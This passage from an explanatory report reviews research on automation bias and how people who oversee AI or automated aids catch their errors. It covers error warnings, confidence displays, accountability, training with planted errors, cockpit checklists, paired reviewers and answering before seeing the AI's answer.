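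One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the dashboard's assessment. In the first task, these people opened about 15 pages of detailed information about applicants' qualifications, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. The planted errors weren't in the transcripts, so this extra reading could not expose them.

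The warned group did not make significantly better choices. In the first task they picked, on average, 4.39 of the five best applicants, compared with 4.10 in the group with basic instructions. In the second they picked 4.39, compared with 4.46. But they rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. This is worrying because an overseer who feels more certain after a little extra reading may be less willing to check again.

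Kupfer and colleagues conclude that employers should tell people about possible errors, both to reduce automation bias and to improve decisions. Their results give weak support to the first claim and none to the second. They report that the warned group tended to check more on every measure, but their figures show that this group spent less time on the applicants' main pages in both tasks. The experiment could also have missed a real improvement in decisions, because each group had only about 30 people and most of them already chose well. People who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better applicants, but they may have been more careful or more capable to begin with.

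Chatbots usually carry a much shorter warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". These warnings have the same weakness as "Verify" because they appear under both right and wrong answers.

Prompts that make people think about the answer look more promising. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on AI models that ask clarifying questions, cites experiments in which questions designed to prompt reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims. It also cites research in which methods that encourage deliberation reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. A person has to open the contract to answer "Which clause says this?" but can dismiss the word "Verify" without checking anything. The disadvantage is that people have to do this work even when the answer is right.

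### Showing how sure the system is

A system that can estimate its own chance of error can show people when to check. McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

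The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display reduced the harm from wrong advice, partly because these pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Reversing it matters with ice, where the wrong recovery can make a stall worse.

A pilot can stall by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, so the number of stalls reflects both kinds of mistake. If pilots had simply become more suspicious of the advice, they would have avoided some stalls and caused others. The fall in total stalls is therefore better evidence for this remedy than a fall in commission errors alone would have been.

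The rule for when to check weighs the time a check takes against the loss it is likely to prevent, so it helps to know how confident the AI is in each answer. Suppose again that an AI is wrong on 25 of 100 answers, a check takes three minutes and finds one error in five, and each undetected error wastes 100 minutes. Suppose also that the AI's confidence is high for half its answers, of which 5% are wrong, and low for the other half, of which 45% are wrong.

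| What the overseer checks | Time spent checking | Errors found, on average | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 300 minutes | 5 | 200 minutes |
| The 50 unsure answers | 150 minutes | 4.5 | 300 minutes |
| 50 answers, if the AI's confidence means nothing | 150 minutes | 2.5 | 100 minutes |

If the displayed confidence is informative, the overseer can skip half the checks and still find nearly all the errors a full check would. Otherwise they find only half of them, and may not realise they are missing the rest.

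An AI's confidence was a useful guide to its mistakes in fact-checking research by Jain and colleagues, but a poor one in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

Language models can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people rely less on an answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". This helps only if the model tends to express doubt about answers that are wrong. If it hedged every answer, people would just become more suspicious of all of them, and they would probably learn to ignore the hedging.

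People may also read confidence into features not meant to express it, such as citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model's help. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| When the physician's own answer differed from the model's | No cited source seemed to support the model | At least one did |
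|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: gave up their own answer | 8% | 65% |

Physicians were more likely to follow advice when a source seemed to support it, and the increase was larger for wrong advice than for right advice. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice therefore shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. In these cases, the citation had much the same effect as a high confidence reading would, even when the answer was wrong.

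The comparison does not prove that the citations caused the change. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to think a source supported it. Either way, looking at a source and judging it supportive did little to protect physicians against a wrong answer.

### Making people answerable for the result

If people work less hard because they feel that they share responsibility with a machine, holding them accountable should help. In an experiment with 181 people that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this benefit.

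Someone who has to account for one part of a job will naturally give it more attention, perhaps at the expense of the rest. An employer that measures how quickly overseers clear a queue of AI answers is holding them accountable for speed, which checking the answers reduces.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of the professional pilots in the engine-fire study accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots are already responsible for an aircraft every working day, and an experimenter may not be able to add much to that. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

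*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except among those who were held accountable, where the difference disappeared. The experiment counted all identification errors, so distrusting the aid more would not necessarily have reduced the total. But the gap would also have narrowed if accountability had made students with the better aid reject some of its correct advice.

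Kupfer and colleagues tested a notice of responsibility that an employer might use. It told people that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. It also said that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision.

People who read the notice felt more responsible. They scored 3.5 out of 5 when asked whether they had checked the dashboard because of this legal responsibility, compared with 2.6 in the group with basic instructions. But *Check the box!* found no significant increase in checking in the log of their clicks, and their selections were no better. An organisation that surveyed its overseers after issuing such a notice might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

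Having to explain a decision may not encourage people to disagree with an AI. Someone who followed the dashboard can cite the high rating it gave the applicant, but someone who overruled it needs their own reasons. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment tools to reduce their professional risk were responding to a similar incentive. A notice might work better if people expected someone to check whether their decisions were right, not only whether they could explain them.

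Money is another way to make people care about accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same task.

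Half of the reviewers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not meaningfully change how many wrong values they accepted or right ones they rejected.

In the maze experiments, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer reduced over-reliance. The emissions reviewers, however, had perhaps one chance in ten of winning a small prize for the whole task, an average of about seven or eight pence each. Better pay might have reduced carelessness more, but it could not have supplied knowledge that reviewers lacked. They caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

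### Seeing the aid fail

People may learn more from experiencing an aid's mistakes than from being warned about them. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Manzey and colleagues then compared how many accepted another wrong diagnosis after five or 20 correct ones.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Had not seen the aid fail | Had seen it fail once |
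|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing one failure of the aid was associated with a drop of more than three quarters in students' commission errors. All the students had been told that the aid could be wrong, so this was an improvement over a warning alone.

But almost all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without the experience and two with it erred. The protection may have worn off, but the numbers are much too small to tell.

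The records of what students checked suggest a more lasting effect. Across the longer sessions, those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as it returned. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects people's behaviour for longer than it affects their stated trust.

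The extra checking seems to have taken little more time, since the two groups' verification times did not differ significantly. Manzey and colleagues don't report whether students who had seen a failure rejected more correct diagnoses. Students had little reason to do so in AutoCAMS, because a complete check normally showed whether a diagnosis was right. Distrust could do more harm where the evidence is ambiguous, since people might reject a right answer they could not confirm.

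The benefit also appears limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner and colleagues trained two groups of students on ten faults. For one group, the aid failed to announce two of the ten, and the experimenter told the students afterwards how many faults they had detected. The other group only heard that the aid might fail.

In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. For the second unannounced fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because everyone had by then experienced a failure. The students with experience had also opened more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

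But the two groups accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis about equally often, and they had checked its earlier diagnoses equally poorly. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. With only 23 students in the analysis, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a small effect on how students handled wrong diagnoses, but the results of the two experiments fit together well.

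Operators therefore need to experience failures of each of an aid's main functions during training. That is manageable for an aid that gives alarms and diagnoses, but a language model can invent a source, leave out an exception, misread a table or draw a bad conclusion from accurate facts. Practice at spotting invented sources might not help an overseer notice a missing exception.

### Planted errors in AI output

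Beck and colleagues tested whether early mistakes by an AI make people more careful. The first three values were all correct for one group of reviewers and all wrong for the other. Over the next seven tables, the two groups had similar rates of accepting wrong values and similar rates of rejecting correct ones.

The reviewers did not find out whether their answers were correct, so this result may not contradict the AutoCAMS one. Anyone who accepted the first three wrong values would have thought that the AI had started well, but students in AutoCAMS could hardly miss the aid's mistake. The emissions experiment is a poor test of training with planted errors, because an instructor would reveal each error afterwards. It suggests that employers can't count on overseers to learn from mistakes in their ordinary work if nobody points them out.

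*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examined which habits go with over-reliance. People worked on tasks such as summarising an article or planning a trip with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the model's response. Those who accepted more kept going back to the model's answer.

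A trainer could teach the first set of habits, but it isn't clear that this would help. People who know more about a subject can work independently because they need the model less, and a novice would not gain their knowledge by copying their behaviour.

Planted errors can also teach people to expect too many mistakes. If a third of the answers in a training course are wrong but the AI's real error rate is 3%, overseers may check far more than is worthwhile and reject correct answers they can't confirm. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling people the real error rate and including plenty of correct answers in the practice. They should then measure how many of those correct answers people reject.

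### When it takes more work to reject an answer

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort needed to disagree with the AI. Some reviewers only had to mark a value as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type a correction flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones, although an employer might introduce such a rule to make reviewers think harder.

The 2026 abstract of *Bias in the Loop* presents this effect as harmful, but the reviewers who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct values. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%), though the difference was not significant in a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics. The requirement therefore seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without making their judgments less accurate on average.

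Its effect in ordinary work would depend on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers calculated accuracy from seven values, four wrong and three right. Accuracy rose by two points even though people accepted more wrong values, so the share of right values they rejected must have fallen by about five points or more. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by more than four points. But people would still have accepted more of the AI's mistakes, which could outweigh the gain in accuracy if a single mistake can do serious harm.

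The AI's error rate matters just as much when choosing reviewers. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey on their attitudes a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more wrong values and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. But more than half of the values were wrong, which was bound to make scepticism look useful. The same reviewers might do worse than more trusting ones when checking an AI that made one mistake in 50.

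## Checklists

A checklist fixes in advance what a person must check and in what order, so the checks shouldn't depend on how suspicious the person feels. US regulations require airlines to have one for each type of aircraft, designed so that pilots don't have to remember which items to check.

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes two main ways to use a checklist. In the challenge-and-response method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads each item aloud, both look at the switch or gauge, and the other announces its state. In the do-list method, the pilots set up the aircraft as they go through the list. One reads an item, and the other sets it and announces the result.

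Challenge-and-response gives the crew a second chance to find a mistake. If pilots forgot to set a switch on one flight in 100, and found nine in ten of those mistakes by using the checklist, they would leave the switch unset on only one flight in 1,000. But this works only if they look at the switch. A pilot who wrongly remembers setting it, and answers from memory, will say it is set when it is not.

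A checklist applies even when an aid gives no advice, unlike a prompt such as "Verify", which appears beside the advice. It could therefore help with omission errors, which Skitka's prompt did not reduce. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a flight on which the captain forgot to set a navigation radio. The crew found the mistake when they reached the item "Navigation radios" on the approach checklist.

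Airlines disagree about how long a checklist should be. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that flew the Boeing 757 and found that one had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while the other had 13. A short list leaves more things unchecked, but pilots in a hurry are more likely to rush or skip a long one. A long list also leaves more room for interruptions. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation calls any checklist with at least two items "a trap, an invitation for an interruption".

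Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that people omit about one item in 100 from an ordinary written list, but only three in 1,000 if they can mark each item as done. If omissions are independent, someone using a 50-item list would miss at least one item 39% of the time without marks and 14% with them. For 13 items, the figures would be 12% and 4%. Marks help people keep their place, but someone can mark an item without looking at it.

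### How pilots use checklists on real flights

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, without telling the crews exactly what the study was about. Some pilots took out the checklist card at night but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card, left it in its slot and recited the items from memory. Pilots often gave the correct reply as soon as they heard an item, without checking it, particularly when they were busy before landing. Degani and Wiener describe these habits but don't count them, so their study can't show how common the habits were.

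A similar habit may have contributed to the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in the late 1980s. The crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wing extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one pilot reads out "flaps" and another gives the correct reply, "fifteen fifteen green light", less than a second later.

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the actual value wherever possible, instead of "set" or "checked". They quote a pilot who had replied "checked and set" before takeoff while the instruments still showed a landing speed. Having to read out the speed might have exposed the mistake. But the Delta crew's reply was specific and still wrong. A specific reply is probably better evidence that someone looked when the correct value changes from flight to flight, as the amount of fuel does, because a pilot can't recite it from habit.

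For a study with Dismukes, the airline pilot Berman sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however minor. Of the 899 he recorded, 194 involved checklists.

| What the crew did | Times observed | Times someone corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Set items while reading the list, instead of beforehand | 48 | 1 |
| Replied without looking, or gave a wrong reply | 43 | 7 |
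| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Went through the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the checklist | 13 | 10 |
| All checklist deviations | 194 | 28 (14%) |

Crews usually corrected a failure to start the checklist, probably because the other pilot was expecting to hear it, but they corrected only 10% of the other deviations. A pilot who replies without looking sounds just like one who has looked, so the other pilot may have nothing to notice. Some pilots may also have noticed a deviation but thought it too minor to mention.

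Dismukes and Berman suggest several reasons why pilots reply to a checklist item without looking. A pilot may remember setting the item a moment earlier, and written procedures are often vague about whether that memory is enough. But pilots can easily confuse it with a memory of setting the same item on another flight, perhaps only a few hours before. Replies can also become so automatic that pilots don't realise they haven't looked.

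In some of these cases, pilots may have looked without seeing. On one flight, the captain answered "On" to an item about the air supply from a small auxiliary engine, although the supply was off. He may have glanced at the switch and seen the setting he expected. Dismukes and Berman note that a glance of less than 300 milliseconds is too short to take in the information adequately.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers drew them from general psychology and did not discuss the deviations with the crews. Berman also had to judge where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he could not always tell whether they had looked at an item.

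A careless check rarely has bad consequences for the pilot. On the 31 flights whose outcomes the researchers analysed, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The item being checked is nearly always in the right position, so a pilot who stops looking will usually still give correct answers.

The crews still did most of the checks properly. One airline's checklists for a single aircraft type contained 197 challenge-and-response items, so the study's average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be about one for every 60 items. Dismukes and Berman put the rate at well under 1%, because a pilot can deviate in several ways on each item.

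However, a low rate of deviations doesn't show how many mistakes the checklists caught. Crews made 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems, and someone corrected 32 of them. Some of the errors involved items that weren't on a checklist, and pilots found some errors in other ways. The study also had no flights without checklists for comparison, so it can't show how much checklists improved safety.

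### When the checklist fills itself in

An electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items, which a paper card can't. Some versions also detect switch positions and mark items as complete. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, a Boeing paper (Boorman, 2001), argues that these tools reduce or eliminate several kinds of error that people make with paper lists. A 1982 simulator study cited by Degani and Wiener gives this some support. Crews in the study made significantly fewer errors with a checklist that detected the state of the aircraft than with paper, although they took longer.

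An automated checklist can cause an error. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a simulated emergency that involved shutting down an engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% followed the advice, while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

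The pilots who used the paper checklist provide a baseline, which studies of commission errors often lack. A quarter of them shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice to do so. The automated checklist therefore accounts for at most 50 percentage points of the 75 percent error rate among pilots who used it.

Even that difference may depend on very few crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions, using 12 airline crews in a NASA simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, and the other marked items as complete automatically. The engine results may come from the same 12 crews. If four crews used each checklist, 75% and 25% would mean three crews and one crew. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about half the time.

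Jovchevski and colleagues also report only one figure for the automated checklist, so we can't tell from their account whether having to acknowledge each item protected anyone. That would be useful to know, because many employers could easily add a confirmation button to an AI's output.

The explanation for the error is more convincing than the percentages. Mosier and her co-authors concluded that crews are likely to gather less information if a checklist encourages them to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the aircraft's systems. They expected the same problem when crews carry out the steps from memory. A pilot has to look at the gauge to answer an item on a paper checklist properly, but can skip doing so if a screen already shows an answer.

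A display can mislead a crew even when its sensors are working. Degani and Wiener quote an incident report in which the control tower told a crew leaving San Diego that their aircraft seemed to have an open hatch. Before starting the engines, one of the pilots had cleared the messages from the screen during a test, believing that any that still applied would come back automatically. When the captain recalled the messages by hand, they showed two open doors. Until then, the pilots could not have told from the empty screen whether the doors were closed or the warning had disappeared.

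The two Boeing 757 checklists differed in length partly because airlines disagreed about how far to rely on warning displays. Boeing left out items that the aircraft's warning system would announce, but some airlines still made pilots check them. Critics of the shorter list could point to the Delta crash and to Northwest Airlines Flight 255, which also took off without its flaps extended. In both cases, a system that should have warned the crew failed to do so. If the Delta pilots had looked at the flap controls when they reached the flap item on their checklist, they could have found the mistake without the warning.

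### Checklists for people who review AI output

An employer could give people who review an AI's output a similar checklist. Its value would depend largely on where the reviewer has to look to answer each question. For example, if an AI summarises a contract and gives the notice period as 90 days when the contract period is 30, a question that requires the reviewer to look at the contract could reveal the error.

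One possible question is whether the summary is clear and its reasoning sound. The reviewer can answer this without opening the contract, so a well-written summary with the wrong number would pass. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, so a rubric of such questions would have helped them little. A specific question about contradictions might help more, because readers often miss them, but it would not help with a mistake that the AI repeats consistently.

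The AI could also fill in the list, so that the reviewer sees a tick beside "Notice period matches the contract". This is much like the automated cockpit checklist, because the tick shows what the AI has concluded about its own work. Shi and colleagues gave raters something similar, mostly completed subtasks, and when the AI was wrong, raters who used them were less accurate than unaided raters. That is some reason to be wary of pre-filled forms.

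Leaving the checklist's boxes empty isn't enough if the AI writes the questions. The questions that GPT-4 wrote for participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did not help them resist its mistakes. If an AI has misread a clause in the contract, its questions may not cover that clause.

A better item would require the reviewer to write down the notice period and its clause number from the signed contract. The answer changes from one contract to the next, so the reviewer can't give it from habit. They could still copy both details from the AI's summary, so the employer could hide the summary until the reviewer has filled in the item. This takes more time, and doing it for every detail would mean doing most of the work by hand, so it makes sense mainly for details where a mistake would have serious consequences.

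Such a list could also help with omissions. If the employer knows that every contract should contain certain clauses, the reviewer can look for each one in the contract, whether or not it appears in the AI's output. A list based on that output would include only the clauses the AI had identified.

The wording of checklist items matters too. Dismukes and Berman saw pilots answer the item "Hydraulics" after checking the pump switches on the overhead panel but not the gauges in front of them. A reviewer who has to confirm that "figures and citations are correct" could check the figures and forget the citations. Splitting the item in two makes it clearer but lengthens the list.

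Checklists suit tasks for which the employer can specify the right evidence in advance. Before takeoff, the correct position of each switch is known, and the same switches matter on every flight. An employer can also list many of the facts to check in a contract, but not every way an AI might misjudge a legal argument. A checklist also doesn't give reviewers expertise they lack. Beck and colleagues' reviewers missed most of the emissions figures that broke the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Turning each rule into a question might have made reviewers apply it more often, though some might still have misunderstood it.

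Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools called "reflection machines" and "defeaters", which are meant to add friction and make people think more critically about a system's recommendations. Like checklists, these tools will probably work best if they lead people to evidence outside the AI's answer, because someone can think hard about a persuasive explanation and still have no way to discover that it is wrong.

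An employer can't judge these lists by counting completed forms, because a reviewer can fill one in without checking anything. Dismukes and Berman suggest simulator training that includes unexpected faults, which pilots should find if they use the checklist carefully. An employer could likewise mix AI answers with known mistakes into the reviewers' work, then compare how many of those mistakes reviewers catch with and without the list. It should also count the correct answers they reject.

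## Second people and independent cross-checks

A cockpit checklist gives a second pilot the chance to catch what the first one missed. How much a second check adds depends on whether it is independent of the first, meaning that the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail.

Suppose two people each miss 40% of an AI's errors. If their checks are independent, the second person also misses 40% of the errors that get past the first, so 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If both people miss the same errors, 40% get past both, and the second person catches nothing the first missed.

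Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for pairs of AI models that judge the same claims, and it works equally well for people:

P(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two checks' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the miss rates are equal, *ρ* is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss together.

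| Correlation between the misses | Errors that get past both people | Share of the first person's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In all three rows, each person catches 60% of the errors. An employer who tested the two reviewers on different errors would therefore not learn how well they work as a pair. To find out, the employer would have to give both reviewers the same errors and count how many both missed.

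Two people can miss the same errors even if they never communicate, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and each person misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each person misses 40% of all errors, but 25% get past both, rather than the 16% expected if their misses were independent.

Checks can also share a source, like the two position estimates that the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm compared.

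### Pilots in pairs

Most early experiments on automation bias tested people working alone, but airliners have two pilots. A 2001 cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues was an exception, with 48 airline pilots flying in crews of two. The crews did no better than individuals, and training and prompts did not help them.

The comparison with individuals is less direct than it sounds. Skitka reports that a NASA simulation run alongside her student experiments, apparently this one, had only two-person crews. If it is the same simulation, the individuals must have been pilots in other studies. The experiment with 144 students included people working alone, but its "co-pilots" had multiplication problems to do, so its finding that a second person didn't help is weak evidence about full-time checkers.

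Still, a second pilot probably adds less than the simple arithmetic suggests, because both pilots see the same alert and have learned the same things about what usually accompanies it. A false fire warning can lead both to expect signs of fire. If they react without checking the engine gauges, which are independent of the warning, their judgments aren't independent of each other.

Each pilot may also leave the checking to the other, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. Other research has found that the presence of others can make people work harder, so it was not obvious in advance which effect would be stronger in a cockpit.

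### Leaving the check to a partner

The error counts in these studies couldn't show whether people with a partner checked less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded the checks directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. Participants had to open two readings to verify a diagnosis, and they also had two other tasks.

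Some participants were solely responsible for the diagnoses. The others believed they shared this job with a person behind a partition, and that a check by either would count for both.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 |
| A person with a partner | 85 |
| The two partners combined | 125 |

Together, the partners covered 125 of the 144 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as often as people working alone and they had skipped diagnoses independently. They made about 57 more full checks than someone working alone but covered only 13 more diagnoses, because they often checked the same ones.

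The shortfall came from each partner checking less. If partners checking at those rates had chosen diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 119 between them, so they did not skip the same diagnoses unusually often. Their advantage over a single person was clearest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

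The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the second person. It also measured checks rather than mistakes caught, since the automation never failed. The researchers had told participants that only the team's result mattered, so doing less was reasonable, rather than simply lazy, if a partner was covering the same diagnoses.

In the 2018 follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. This suggests that an employer who requires two signatures on an AI's output should find out what each signatory missed, because each has less reason to check if mistakes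 count only against the pair.

Adding even more people could make matters worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies safety in hazardous organisations, in which each new person lowers everybody's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually become less reliable.

### People check more before they disagree

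An independent source can help only if people consult it, and they seem to do so mostly when they are about to go against the automation. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, gave one group an assistant whose cues were right 90% of the time and another group an assistant whose cues were right 10% of the time. The two were equally informative, because doing the opposite of what the second assistant indicated would also be right 90% of the time. Yet only the people with the second assistant put a lot of effort into checking its cues.

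*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found the same pattern with 80 students who inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant. A check took about eight seconds, during which students could not work on their other task, but it always revealed the right decision. Students whose alarms were right only 10% of the time checked nearly all of them. When alarms were right 90% of the time, the most common response was to follow them without checking.

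Because they checked more, students with the far worse alarms made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 87% for students with the better alarms. But the extra checking reduced their other work. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about a fifth less of it than students in a similar experiment who had no way to check.

This asymmetry is hard to defend as a sensible use of time. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so a check that prevented a mistake one time in ten was worth 0.4 points on average. That value was the same whether they were about to obey a good alarm or ignore a bad one, so if a check was worth eight seconds in one case, it was worth as long in the other.

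The students may have been more afraid of missing a fault than of reacting to a false alarm, even though both carried the same penalty. That would make them careful about ignoring alarms, but it doesn't fully explain what they did when no alarm sounded. One group had a system whose green light was right 93% of the time. Accepting it without a check meant a 7% risk of missing a fault, not much less than the 10% risk of ignoring an unreliable alarm, yet these students checked only about 40% of green lights. The comparison is rough because it involves different groups, but it suggests that people demand less evidence to agree with a system than to contradict it.

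Checking also depended on how busy people were. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but adding a third task led students with the worst alarms to ignore most of them instead of checking.

Someone who reviews an AI's answers may likewise open the sources mainly when they already suspect a mistake. This would help them avoid rejecting right answers, but would do little to catch wrong answers that look convincing, because the reviewer wouldn't think to check those. An employer could counter this by requiring a full check of some randomly chosen approvals.

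### A second human reviewer

The most encouraging evidence for asking another person comes from *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of people making decisions with an AI's recommendations. Participants who could ask human peers for a second opinion accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, as long as the peers mostly agreed with the AI.

When peers seldom disagree with the AI, an objection is a useful sign that something unusual has happened with that answer. But if they object to half of its answers and the AI is usually right, most of their objections will be mistaken.

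Asking for a second opinion only when in doubt takes much less time than having two people review everything. But the person whose judgment needs checking then decides when to ask, and someone who finds a wrong answer convincing has no reason to ask.

The information a second reviewer sees probably matters as much as who the reviewer is. Two reviewers who read the same persuasive explanation are in much the same position as two pilots reacting to the same alert. Showing the second reviewer the first one's approval gives them another reason to agree. A reviewer who works from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer, is more likely to make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the AI's output made mistakes more like the AI's than raters who worked without it did.

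### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A single reviewer can gain some independence by deciding on an answer before looking at the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts automatic acceptance by making people commit to a judgment or wait for information. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in single-decision tasks.

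*AI Watchdog* cites a later, less successful test in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least effective for the people who most need prompting to think. The task may also have been a bad fit, since violence is hard to predict and a person's first judgment gives them little basis for resisting the AI.

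Forming their own answer doesn't protect people who give it up as soon as the AI disagrees, as many physicians did when a cited source seemed to support the model. Recchia and colleagues predicted that people who answered first and then questioned a model would end up more accurate than the model, but the participants ended up less accurate.

Always insisting on one's own answer would usually be worse, as it would be for the radiologists who were less accurate than the AI. Disagreements are more useful for deciding which answers to investigate. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90, while a reviewer is right on 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, which contain seven of the AI's ten mistakes, so the reviewer could investigate only those 34. The reviewer would miss the other three mistakes, having given the same wrong answers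 as the AI.

This method is slow, since the reviewer has to answer all 100 questions first. If that takes as long as doing the job without AI, the AI has improved the quality of the work but saved no time. The method is better suited to decisions where a first judgment is quick, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, than to a report that would take a day to write. For longer work, a reviewer could settle a few important points in advance, such as the annual revenue they expect to see.

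### Outside sources

A person can also check the AI's answer against a source other than the AI. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. People given Wikipedia passages were misled less often by ChatGPT's mistakes than people given its explanations, but they took longer and were less accurate when ChatGPT was right.

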